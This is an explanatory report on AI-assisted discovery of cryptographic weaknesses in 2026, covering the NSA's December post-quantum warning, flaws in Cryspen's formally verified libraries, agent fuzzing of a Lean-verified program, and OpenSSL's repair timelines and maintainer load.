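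By contrast, anyone can check the HAWK attack on a small key by running it, as the cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). He adds that a machine-checked proof could help verify attacks too large to run, but only if the theorem is stated correctly.

Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. None of these attacks affects a system in use.

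### The December warning

Weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 affect cryptography in use. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing recent discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. It advised operators to list the algorithms they depend on, require post-quantum products when they buy equipment, and plan to replace hardware they cannot update.

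The accompanying guidance also tells operators to remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had made the discoveries. The statement leaves the main technical questions unanswered.

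| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Where are they? | In the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Withheld |
| How much easier do they make an attack? | Withheld, although the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public |
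| How do they work, and when did the companies find them? | Withheld, except that the discoveries came in recent months |

There are a few clues about which algorithms are involved. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, says it understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, without a quantum computer. Nobody has shared the details with it (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, 2026). The day after the NSA's warning, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA with the P-256 curve. This suggests that elliptic curves may be involved, but Google's announcement does not mention the discoveries.

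Some experts had urged calm before the companies confirmed their role. They said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). Former officials quoted in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) suggested that the changes were meant more to prepare for an uncertain future than to respond to a major break.

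The joint statement makes it harder to treat the warning as purely precautionary. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA briefed, also told the press that the discovery was new and valid. An algorithm can have a real weakness and still be impractical to break, as with seven-round AES, and outsiders cannot yet tell how close this weakness comes to a practical attack.

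The discoveries are separate from the lattice papers Anthropic published on 30 November, which describe a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. A panel of independent cryptographers judged the attack far from practical. Even a practical attack on lattices would not invalidate Amazon's proofs that ML-KEM and ML-DSA code matches its specification, but the specification would no longer be secure.

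For the same reason, no library patch can repair the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found. A patch can make code follow its algorithm correctly or add a different algorithm. But both ends of a connection have to support the replacement before they can stop depending on the weak algorithm, and websites may need new certificates. Some devices check updates with a signature key built into their hardware, and the NSA warns that owners may have to replace these devices. New algorithms also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

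Several organizations besides OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their plans to move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Cloudflare changed its target from 2029 to 2027, and Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February 2027. NIST is considering retiring older algorithms sooner than planned. The move will quickly bring a lot of new code into use, and proofs like Amazon's can exclude some of the mistakes in it before attackers find them.

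## What flaws have been found in formally verified libraries?

Formally verified cryptographic libraries still contain flaws, although their makers advertise verification as a safeguard. The most detailed record of such flaws concerns libcrux and hpke-rs, two Rust libraries from the company Cryspen. Libcrux contains ML-KEM, ML-DSA and several older algorithms, and hpke-rs implements the encryption scheme HPKE. Projects at Google, the messaging app Signal and the group-messaging library OpenMLS use code from them.

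*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in code that no proof covered, and four were in specifications or proofs. The current version of the paper calls the company CE Labs.

The study provides little evidence about what AI can find, since neither its abstract nor the related posts by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, mention AI tools. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) attributes three of the findings to "a careful read" of the code. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* describes an audit method that needs only a text editor and command-line tools. Kobeissi may have used a model without mentioning it, but there is no basis for saying that AI found these flaws.

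### Flaws outside the proofs

libcrux uses a special Arm instruction to speed up SHA-3, a hash function that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. For processors without that instruction, it has a fallback in ordinary code, which no proof covered. The fallback passed the wrong arguments and so computed wrong hashes. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that the same seed produced different ML-DSA keys and signatures on an Ampere processor and an Apple one. A test that signs and verifies on a single machine would probably have passed, because both steps would use the same wrong hash.

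A different bug caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the part of its protocol that keeps replacing the encryption keys, because versions of the ML-KEM code for different processors handled byte order differently. Red Sky Alliance reports that the failures affected users on several operating systems until a fix arrived.

The hpke-rs library did not check whether an X25519 key exchange had produced a shared secret of zero, although the HPKE standard requires software to stop when this happens. In X25519, each side multiplies the other's public point by its own secret number, which is always a multiple of 8. For a few special points, multiplying by any multiple of 8 gives zero. An attacker who supplies one of these points as a public key forces the shared secret to zero, and anyone can then work out the encryption keys.

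HPKE makes a nonce for each message by combining a fixed starting value with a message counter. The standard allows the counter to approach 2⁹⁶, but hpke-rs stored it in 32 bits. According to OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0071* (2026), the counter in a release build silently returned to zero after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) operations, and the nonces began to repeat. A debug build would have stopped with an error. At 1,000 messages a second, a session would start repeating nonces after about 50 days.

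The severity ratings differ here too. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), from a database of flaws in Rust packages, scores the counter bug 9.3 (Critical). Cryspen rated it medium, according to Symbolic Software. RustSec scored the bug as if an attack needed no special conditions, when it requires four billion messages, so Cryspen's rating seems fairer for most programs.

Some flaws were in the unverified code around the verified code. In a Cryspen protocol library, the verified AES-GCM code correctly returned an error for a forged message, but the unverified code that called it crashed the whole program on any error. The calling code included a line that would have handled the error properly, but it was commented out.

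Two more of the nine flaws were in the code that decides whether an ML-DSA signature is valid. One step should reject a signature if any number in it is too large. For ML-DSA-65, the limit is 524,092, but a doubled constant raised it to 1,048,380. The signature format cannot hold a number above 524,288, so the check never rejected anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) points out that a dishonest signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepts and other libraries reject. That could cause trouble in a system whose members must agree on which signatures are valid, but the post does not demonstrate a forgery by someone without the signing key.

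### Errors in the specifications and proofs

ML-KEM compresses numbers by rounding them to d bits. To restore one, software multiplies the compressed value y by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so programmers add half the divisor first:

Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

In its decompression function, Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The right amount is 1664 for the compression function just above it in the file, which divides by 3329. With d = 4 and y = 1, the correct answer is 208, but the specification gives 312. Symbolic Software lists five values of d and writes that the specification is wrong on every input for each of them. This is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the specification is wrong on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

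The Rust code used the correct formula, so users got correct results. An attempt to prove that the code matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error in the specification, but Cryspen's build system accepted the module without checking its proof.

The ML-KEM specification also left out an inverse number theoretic transform during encryption, so it added a transformed polynomial to two polynomials in ordinary form. The Rust code included the inverse transform.

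Another error was in a libcrux proof about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095. A lemma, an intermediate statement in the proof, wrongly limited each result to a single bit. Someone had probably copied the limit from the function for one-bit numbers.

Proof software should reject a false lemma like this, but it never checked this one. The build system treated the module as slow and skipped slow modules by default. With checking skipped, the procedure for proving such lemmas accepted all of them. Symbolic Software found no automated job in the repository that turned on full checking. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

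The fourth error is in Cryspen's formal model of vector instructions on Intel processors. Its definition of multiplication took two numbers, x and y, but returned x·x.

Symbolic Software concludes that about forty assumptions behind the ML-DSA proofs for these processors are false. This probably overstates the practical damage. Cryspen hid the definition of multiplication from the prover, which instead uses unproved rules. By Symbolic Software's own account, those rules describe x·y, so most proofs would be about the right operation. But the rules contradict the definition, so a proof that used both could establish any statement, even a false one. The error did not affect users, because the compiled program uses the processor's real multiplication.

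### Five types of boundary failure

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen flaws into five types, which Red Sky Alliance summarizes.

| What goes wrong | A flaw that fits |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model in the proof | The SHA-3 fallback |
| Code that calls a verified primitive leaves out a check or mishandles an error | The missing X25519 check |
| The specification is consistent but leaves out a rule that some applications need | ECDSA code that accepts two versions of a signature |
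| Code that joins verified pieces into a complete function uses the wrong order or the wrong variable | An ML-DSA check that tests the previous count instead of the current one |
| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The decompression constant |

The ECDSA entry is debatable. If (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, n − s), because changing the sign of s turns the point R into −R, which has the same x-coordinate. Bitcoin's rules exclude one of the two so that nobody can change a transaction's identifier. The ECDSA standard allows both, so a general-purpose library that accepts both is following the standard.

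### Cryspen's reply and HACL*'s record

On 12 February 2026 Cryspen answered the first set of findings. Bhargavan (2026) argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a verified library can still have bugs, because its guarantees cover only the verified modules. The rest, including the compiler, the proof tools and any processor-specific code, needs careful review and testing. Proofs remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, so reviewers can concentrate on what remains.

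Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, writes that the repository documents which modules and properties Cryspen has proved, and that libcrux is still a pre-release. He also takes the blame for the SHA-3 fallback, which never ran on the newer Arm machines he used for testing. As of that date, he knew of no bugs in the verified code.

His best evidence comes from HACL*, the older verified library he helped build. Its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from about 245,000 lines of F*. Another 1,800 lines of supporting C code, a little over 1% of all the C and assembly, have no proofs. Over the library's nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the supporting code, such as mishandled byte order on unusual platforms.

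Bhargavan does not say how many bugs the supporting code had, and as a developer of HACL* he has an interest in its reputation. Ordinary use also reveals a byte-order bug much faster than a rare arithmetic error. Still, Firefox and Linux have run HACL* code for years, and such a large imbalance is hard to explain by chance.

Symbolic Software replied the same day with the first three specification and proof errors. It also complained that Bhargavan had addressed only two of the six flaws known by then, leaving out the nonce reuse and the missing X25519 check.

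The two sides define a bug in verified code differently. None of the four errors inside the proofs made a program give a wrong answer, so Bhargavan's statement holds for the code that people run. But Kobeissi is right that Cryspen had listed some properties as proved when nobody had fully checked them. Bhargavan also writes that Cryspen merges a change only after all the code passes verification, but the build files that Symbolic Software quotes contradict this for slow modules.

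In March, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reported five more bugs in Cryspen's TLS and embedded software. One made a TLS component reject about 75% of valid P-256 signatures. Each signature contains two 32-byte numbers, r and s, and the signature format puts an extra zero byte in front of a number if its first bit is 1. The code rejected any number longer than 32 bytes. Each number has an even chance of needing the extra byte, so the code accepted only about a quarter of valid signatures.

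Bertie, a TLS client also made by Cryspen, did not check whether a server's certificate was genuine. Researchers had used Bertie in work on verifying TLS, but a proof about the rest of the protocol does not protect a user who connects to an impostor.

Symbolic Software also says Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes, blocked it on GitHub, called its disclosures "irresponsible" and then applied the fixes without credit. However, Cryspen's libcrux advisory, reproduced by GCVE (2026), names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the problems, and GCVE's copy of the hpke-rs advisory credits him with two more. Cryspen revised both advisories, so it may have added his name later.

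Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. Cryspen sells high-assurance software, and Symbolic Software released a competitor to hpke-rs in May (Symbolic Software, *hpke-ng*, 2026). Readers can check the main technical points themselves, because Kobeissi's posts give the file and line for many of the errors.

### How other projects manage the boundary

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified code, so he does not treat them as unique to Cryspen. The main difference is how Amazon manages them. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon runs its proofs automatically on every change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. In its project description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-lc-verification*, Amazon claims proofs only for "portions" of the library. Running every proof on every change would have exposed libcrux's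 false lemma, but not a specification error that no proof depended on.

Amazon's approach has gaps too. Its AWS-LC library now gets its ML-KEM code from the open-source project mlkem-native. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), a conference talk abstract, presents mlkem-native as a case where the chosen verification method missed a problem. *Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web* (2026) mentions early mistakes in the project's wrapper code, including a four-byte over-read and a failure to erase secret data. The developers fixed these before AWS-LC adopted the code.

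Microsoft's library SymCrypt uses an attribute, "verify", to label the source code covered by proofs, according to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026). The proofs don't cover the interface to C. The researchers also test their models of processor instructions by comparing the results with those of real processors. This should quickly expose a definition that computes x·x instead of x·y. While writing the proofs, they found some minor flaws in the Rust code.

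### The Hax translation tool

Cryspen writes its post-quantum code in Rust and uses a tool called Hax to translate it into F* for the proofs. If the translation changes what the code means, a valid proof may not apply to the program that people run.

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, April 2026) identifies three ways formal verification can miss flaws. The translation can distort the code, the tool's libraries can leave an operation undefined, and programmers can insert statements that nobody has proved. Kobeissi wrote five examples to demonstrate the problem.

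**Unproved assumptions.** Hax's `assume!` command does nothing in Rust but adds an assumption to the F* version. One example sets a bit of an Ed25519 key that it should clear, then uses `assume!` to state that the bit is clear. This assumption contradicts the code, and because anything follows from a contradiction, F* accepts whatever the programmer claims next.

Another flaw affects the loop at the centre of ML-DSA signing, which tries random values until one passes a test so that the signatures don't reveal the private key. Hax translates the loop into a form with a number that must get smaller on each pass. If the programmer does not supply one, Hax uses 0 every time, and the requirement becomes 0 < 0, which is impossible. As a result, F* cannot prove anything useful about what the loop does.

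In another example, Hax's model assumes that a program stops when an integer overflows, as it does in a debug build. In a release build, the integer wraps around instead, the same behavior that made the hpke-rs counter dangerous.

F* fully verified three of the five examples. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, the two with open-ended loops failed because of an unrelated limitation in F*, and projects using Hax usually accept such modules without full checking.

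These examples demonstrate what could go wrong rather than flaws in released software, and some contain no mistake at all. The ChaCha20 cipher, for instance, is correct, but F* would also have accepted it with the wrong rotation amounts. Ordinary test vectors would catch wrong rotation amounts. Kobeissi says that only a direct test of the secret number would catch the Ed25519 bug, but standard vectors should also catch it, because they list the public key that each seed should produce and the wrong bit changes that key.

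Kobeissi accepts that Hax does verify code with fixed-length loops and clearly bounded arithmetic, a common kind of code in cryptography. The loop problem needs a one-line fix, and he told Hax's maintainers about it before publishing. Fixing other gaps, such as the way Hax discards information about references to memory, would require a redesign.

### AI agents aimed at verified code

No one appears to have published a test of an AI agent aimed specifically at the formally verified part of a cryptographic library. AISLE searched AWS-LC, but it is not known how much of that effort went into the verified primitives.

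The closest test involved lean-zip, a compression program. Ten AI agents had written the program and its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The program's main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked a compression program verified in Lean over a weekend. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used several sanitizers and wrote 48 malicious files based on known flaws in other compression software.

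After about 105.8 million fuzzing runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs outside the proofs:

- **Archive parser:** lean-zip trusted the size stated in a ZIP file. A 156-byte file could claim to hold several exabytes and crash the program. No theorem covered this parser.
- **Lean's runtime:** to store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. If n was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to a tiny number, and the program then wrote past the end of the buffer. Every Lean program relies on this C++ code.

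This is weaker evidence for proofs than it appears, because the result is probably due largely to Lean's ordinary safety checks, which prevent most memory errors even in programs without theorems. Yang and colleagues (2011) provide a better comparison. They tested C compilers with random programs, and in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, they found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes.

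AI has also helped people find flaws in proof software. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) in The Lean Language Reference, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The bug let a malicious program running in the same process make the kernel accept a false theorem, though Lean's developers note that such a program already had simpler ways to do this.

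Six days later, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which could be exploited even against the tool they recommend for checking untrusted proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Ramana Kumar with finding it and does not mention AI.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a third problem, which the firm found while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. A text operation gave an empty string under Lean's logical definition but returned the whole text when compiled. The researchers combined the two results to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. This works only in proofs that use an option to trust compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption.

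Someone would have to construct a bad proof deliberately to trigger any of the three bugs, and none is known to have affected a proof about cryptographic code. They matter most to people who accept proofs from strangers. In an honest project like SymCrypt, whose proofs use Lean, a wrong specification is a more likely source of error than these bugs.

### How to measure resistance

The lean-zip test had no unverified program for comparison, and Kobeissi chose only libraries with proofs for his main study, so neither measures how much proofs help. That would require an equal search of verified and unverified code of similar size.

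*Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web*, which does not mention AI, describes a test that gave the same inputs to five ML-KEM libraries. Two have proofs (libcrux and mlkem-native), and three do not, or not for this code (BoringSSL, CIRCL and Go's standard library). The libraries never disagreed in about 181 million comparisons, so the result does not favour either group. Like any differential test, it would miss timing leaks and mistakes that all five libraries share.

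Reading the code revealed two missing checks on private keys, one in BoringSSL and one in CIRCL, both in unverified code. The maintainers considered neither a vulnerability. The BoringSSL function that lacked the check existed only for testing, but its developers tightened it anyway.

The same project also tested decompression, the function that Cryspen's specification got wrong. There are only 3,122 possible inputs across the five values of d, so the test covered all of them, and CIRCL and Go gave the correct answer every time. Running Cryspen's specification on those inputs would have exposed its error.

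Fixed tests are easy to apply equally to libraries with and without proofs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Crucible*, ran the same conformance tests on 15 implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, some with proofs and some without. But an agent that looks for new flaws adapts as it goes, so equal effort would mean giving it the same budget and several runs on each library. As in the lean-zip test, the experimenters should remove any sign of which code has proofs. Reviewers should then record whether each flaw was in proved code, unproved code or a specification.

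The trial would also need a lot of code. Sources attribute 11 wolfSSL flaws from 2026 to AI, or roughly one per 180,000 lines. If HACL*'s 135,000 generated lines had flaws at the same rate, a similar search would find 0.74 on average and would have about a 48% chance (e^(−0.74)) of finding none, so a clean result would mean very little. The search would have to cover about 545,000 lines to bring that chance below 5%.

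Few collections of verified code are that large, and the calculation wrongly assumes that flaws are spread evenly. An agent's failure to find real flaws in a proved module would be much more informative if it had found most of the errors that researchers planted there. Researchers could also rerun the proofs on the altered code to see which planted errors they exclude.

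## How quickly are the flaws repaired, and do the repairs reach users?

In 2026 OpenSSL took a median of 54 days to release a fix after receiving a report, based on the 46 flaws with report dates in its advisories of 27 January, 7 April, 9 June and 25 August. Many users wait longer because the fix must then go through a Linux distribution or a product maker.

### From report to release

If several people reported a flaw, the wait in this table starts with the first report.

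| Advisory | Flaws | Reports | Shortest and longest wait | Median wait | Repairs that a finder wrote or co-wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12 | 13 | 19 and 138 days | 43 days | 5 |
| 7 April | 7 | 16 | 12 and 91 days | 53 days | 2 |
| 9 June | 18 | 29 | 24 and 130 days | 62.5 days | 5 |
| 25 August | 9 | 15 | 29 and 99 days | 57 days | 2 |

The two High-rated flaws took 43 and 44 days to fix. OpenSSL aims to keep such flaws private for no more than a month, so it missed that aim by about two weeks if the month starts with the report. The median was 71 days for the ten Moderate flaws and 54 for the 34 Low ones. This difference probably means little, because flaws at both levels wait for the next scheduled release and ten is a small sample. For comparison, the Low-rated flaw that Google's machine-written fuzzing target exposed in 2024 took 30 days.

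How long users wait for a repair depends largely on whether it is ready in time for the next release. AISLE reported four Low-rated flaws on 8 January 2026. OpenSSL shipped repairs for two of them after 19 days and for the other two after 89 days. OpenSSL had already received reports of 14 of the 46 flaws, including half of those in the June advisory, when it issued the batch of security fixes before the one that repaired them.

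The longest known wait, which is not in the table, was for CVE-2026-54875, the SM2 timing leak. OpenSSL first handled it as an ordinary bug and released the repair 150 days after the first report. The table may also understate the typical wait, because reports that OpenSSL is still working on do not appear in any advisory.

OpenSSL now publishes many Low-severity flaws before it releases the repaired version. Version 4.1.1 came out on 1 December with 16 security fixes, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). OpenSSL had described eight of those flaws on its website on 10 and 17 November. It published four more on 24 November and planned the repaired versions for 1 December, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件* (2026). People who build OpenSSL from source can apply a fix as soon as it appears in the public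 code, but everyone else had to wait one to three weeks after these flaws were published.

### Who writes the repairs

Four developers, Viktor Dukhovni, Neil Horman, Igor Ustinov and Bob Beck, wrote or co-wrote 23 of the 46 repairs. The finders of the flaws wrote or co-wrote 14.

AISLE's researchers are credited on five of January's repairs and two of April's. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort counts ten such repairs for the company's first 20 findings, so the other three must be for the flaws of September 2025. He says that such a credit means AISLE's AI system generated the patch and the maintainers accepted it with at most minor changes. An OpenSSL developer co-wrote at least one of the repairs. The advisory for CVE-2026-28386 credits the repair to AISLE alone, while OpenSSL's website also credits Alex Gaynor of Anthropic.

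Other finders also sent repairs. Gaynor co-wrote two of the June repairs, and Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits wrote one of the August repairs "in collaboration with OpenAI". Casal's is the only repair among the 46 whose credit names an AI company other than AISLE as a collaborator. Finders wrote or co-wrote at least five more in September and November.

Fixes were not released sooner when the finder supplied a patch. The median wait was 59 days for the 14 flaws that came with a patch and 53.5 days for the other 32. Three researchers from KENTECH, a South Korean university, sent OpenSSL a fix the same day they reported CVE-2026-42764, a crash in the QUIC server. The fix missed the April release 11 days later and shipped 74 days after the report.

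Besides fixing the flaw, a patch has to follow the project's conventions, work in every affected version, break nothing else and satisfy careful reviewers, as Fort notes. CVE-2025-68160, for example, affected seven versions of OpenSSL. Preparing the release adds time, and whoever found the flaw cannot do that for the project.

AISLE's checks of proposed changes can also catch flaws before they ship. Fort says the checks stopped several vulnerabilities in 2025, including a double free in the code for OCSP (a protocol for checking whether a certificate is still valid) and a use-after-free in the code for RSA-OAEP (a form of RSA encryption). Flaws caught this way get no CVE, so they do not appear in counts of flaws found by AI.

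The checks do not catch every flaw. Another double free in OCSP code, CVE-2026-35188, reached versions 3.6 and 4.0. It is unclear whether anyone had asked AISLE's system to examine the change that introduced it.

### Repairs that left something behind

No source describes an AI-written repair to OpenSSL that introduced a new flaw, but one such repair was probably too narrow. The September 2025 repair to the SM2 code left CVE-2026-54875 in the same file, and AISLE's count of ten implies that the company wrote that repair. Neither its system nor OpenSSL's reviewers extended the patch to nearby code.

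People make the same kind of mistake. Tomáš Mráz wrote the January repair for PKCS#12 files, which left out a lower limit on the key length. 日本時事新聞 reports that one of the four flaws published on 24 November also exists because a September repair was incomplete, but it is not clear who wrote that repair or whether AI was involved. These cases are too few to compare AI-written repairs with human ones.

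An incomplete description of a flaw can also leave users exposed. OpenSSL first said that January's High-rated flaw, the overlong nonce in CMS, affected only AuthEnvelopedData messages. Two weeks later Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that it also affected the more common EnvelopedData type, and OpenSSL corrected its advisory. The list of repaired versions stayed the same, so anyone who had already upgraded probably needed to do nothing more. But an organization that never handled AuthEnvelopedData could have put off the upgrade because of the original advisory.

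### The load on maintainers

The 46 flaws came from at least 73 reports, so at least 27 were duplicates. Six groups or individuals reported CVE-2026-28389, a missing check for an optional field in a CMS message, between 13 February and 30 March. The other five reports arrived while the first was waiting for a release, so slow releases cause some of the duplicate work.

Duplicates describe real flaws, but every report takes time to assess. OpenSSL can now receive 70 reports and enquiries in a month. Assuming each took two hours, the total would be 140 hours, close to a full month's work for one person, which shows why Caswell is asking for more funding. Fort says that OpenSSL lists AISLE, alongside IBM, as a supporter that gives services instead of cash.

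The clearest case of unfounded reports comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool and library that relies on a separate cryptographic library for secure connections. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, at the end of January 2026. He explains in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* that bad reports had kept increasing and that "we have to try to brake the flood in order not to drown".

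In slides for a talk on the subject, Stenberg estimates that such reports often make up 30% to 70% of submissions, though he says that the exact rate is hard to assess. He writes that this did not happen two years earlier. He had already tried several remedies, which the Linux news site LWN describes:

- **Disclosure:** a form asked reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then people stopped admitting it.
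- **Bans:** a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.
- **Public shaming:** this reduced the problem but did not end it.

The failure of curl's disclosure form suggests that an attempt to record AI use in OpenSSL's credits could fail too. But curl's reporters had a reason to lie, because they could lose a reward by admitting they had used AI, and people who have already found a real flaw risk less by admitting it.

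Stenberg blames people who submit a model's output without being able to tell whether it is true, rather than AI itself. He knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, which also quotes the project's warning to everyone else: "We will ban you and ridicule you in public". According to his slides, curl works with AISLE and with ZeroPath, another company that makes an AI code analyzer. Joshua Rogers, who has found many flaws with AI and reported some of OpenSSL's for AISLE, told etn.se that ending the bounty was a great idea.

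Removing the reward should discourage people who send reports hoping for easy money. It won't stop sincere reporters who believe a model's mistaken finding, and it may discourage some skilled reporters.

### From OpenSSL to the user

Most people get OpenSSL from their operating system, whose developers have to adopt each repair. The fastest do so within a day. FreeBSD (2026) corrected all its supported versions on 27 January, the day of OpenSSL's advisory. Ubuntu published its repairs for April's flaws one day after OpenSSL did, according to a copy of its notice from un1xn3ws (2026).

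Linux distributions often copy the repair into the version they already use instead of moving to a new one. This avoids unrelated changes that might break other software. OpenSSL told users of the 3.0 series to install 3.0.20, but Ubuntu 22.04 received a package that was still numbered 3.0.2, with a longer suffix. A scanner that reads only the main version number will therefore report a flaw that Ubuntu has already fixed. Ubuntu tells users to restart the computer after the update, because programs that are already running can keep the old code in memory.

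Less serious flaws can take longer. A snapshot of Debian's *CVE-2026-54874*, which tracks the DTLS memory flaw from August, shows that Debian had repaired its current release but not its two older ones. Red Hat recorded the same flaw on 17 August, eight days before OpenSSL's advisory, and still marked it as new a month later (*Bug 2517564 (CVE-2026-54874)*, 2026). Red Hat's customers may already have had the repair by then, because the company tracks repairs to individual products in separate entries.

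Even a minor flaw can create work for many organizations. OSV's *CVE-2026-45446* (2026) links one Low-rated flaw, the forgery with a tag of zeros, to 66 notices from 17 distributors and other sources, although no protocol in OpenSSL uses the affected cipher modes.

Security notices can omit details that users need. On 17 November, CERT-FR, the French government's response team, published *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), which names 4.1.1 as the first safe version in its series, two weeks before that version came out. The notice lists only the 3.5, 4.0 and 4.1 series as affected, but according to OpenSSL's own list, one of the three flaws also affects 3.0, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2. A reader using one of those older versions could wrongly conclude that there was nothing to do.

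Many products contain their own copy of OpenSSL, which an operating-system update does not replace. The manufacturer has to work out whether the product uses the faulty code, build a new version and persuade customers to install it. SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, published its response to April's advisory 22 days later. Its *OpenSSL Release Announcement and Security Advisory* (2026) states that the company's products do not use any of the affected parts.

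Devices are harder to repair. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-2673* (2026) lists the SIMATIC CN 4100, an industrial device from Siemens, as affected by a flaw that can make a TLS connection use a weaker algorithm. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw on 13 March and released repaired versions 25 days later. Owners cannot simply replace the OpenSSL inside the device, so they need Siemens' version 5.0. If a manufacturer has stopped updating a device, the flaw remains as long as the device is in use.

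### Versions without free repairs

OpenSSL still repairs two old series, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, but only customers who pay for premium support receive the new versions. In September 2025, for example, it repaired one of AISLE's first findings publicly in version 3.0.18 but gave the 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 repairs only to those customers (OpenSSL, 2025). Debian's oldest listed release uses 1.1.1 and gets its own security updates, so some users can get free repairs from a distribution. Others have to upgrade, pay or patch the code themselves.

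The arrangement matters more for flaws found with AI. In the four advisories, 12 of the 18 flaws that sources attribute to AI affect version 1.1.1, compared with six of the other 28. Many of the flaws AISLE found were in code for old file formats, while other finders reported more in new code such as QUIC. Repairs to old code are harder to deliver because the same mistakes are also in versions that no longer receive free updates.

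Other versions get no new repairs. OpenSSL still listed 3.3 as vulnerable to several flaws in April, but by June it had stopped analysing that series. The June flaw that lets attackers forge CMS messages affects 3.0, 3.4 and every later series that OpenSSL checked, so 3.3 almost certainly has it too. But 3.3 is not on the list of affected versions, so someone who checks only that list could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

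There appears to be no public survey of how long vulnerable copies of OpenSSL stay in use. Scanning the internet would give only a rough answer. Some web servers disclose their OpenSSL version, but a server that reports 3.0.2 may have all of Ubuntu's repairs or none, because Ubuntu adds repairs without changing that number. A scan would also miss copies inside private networks and in programs that only open or sign files. A better survey would inspect the installed packages and the libraries built into each product, which requires the owners' cooperation.

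## Do these discoveries help defenders or attackers more?

So far, AI discoveries in cryptographic libraries have probably helped defenders more than attackers. Developers have fixed at least 32 flaws that sources credit AI with finding, 21 in OpenSSL and 11 in wolfSSL, and there appears to be no public report of attackers using any of them. But the fixes protect only people who install them. Devices that no longer get updates still have the flaws, and anyone can now read how those flaws work.

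Security experts disagree about how long this advantage will last. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier expects both attackers and defenders to use AI to find vulnerabilities. In June 2026, intelligence agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026).

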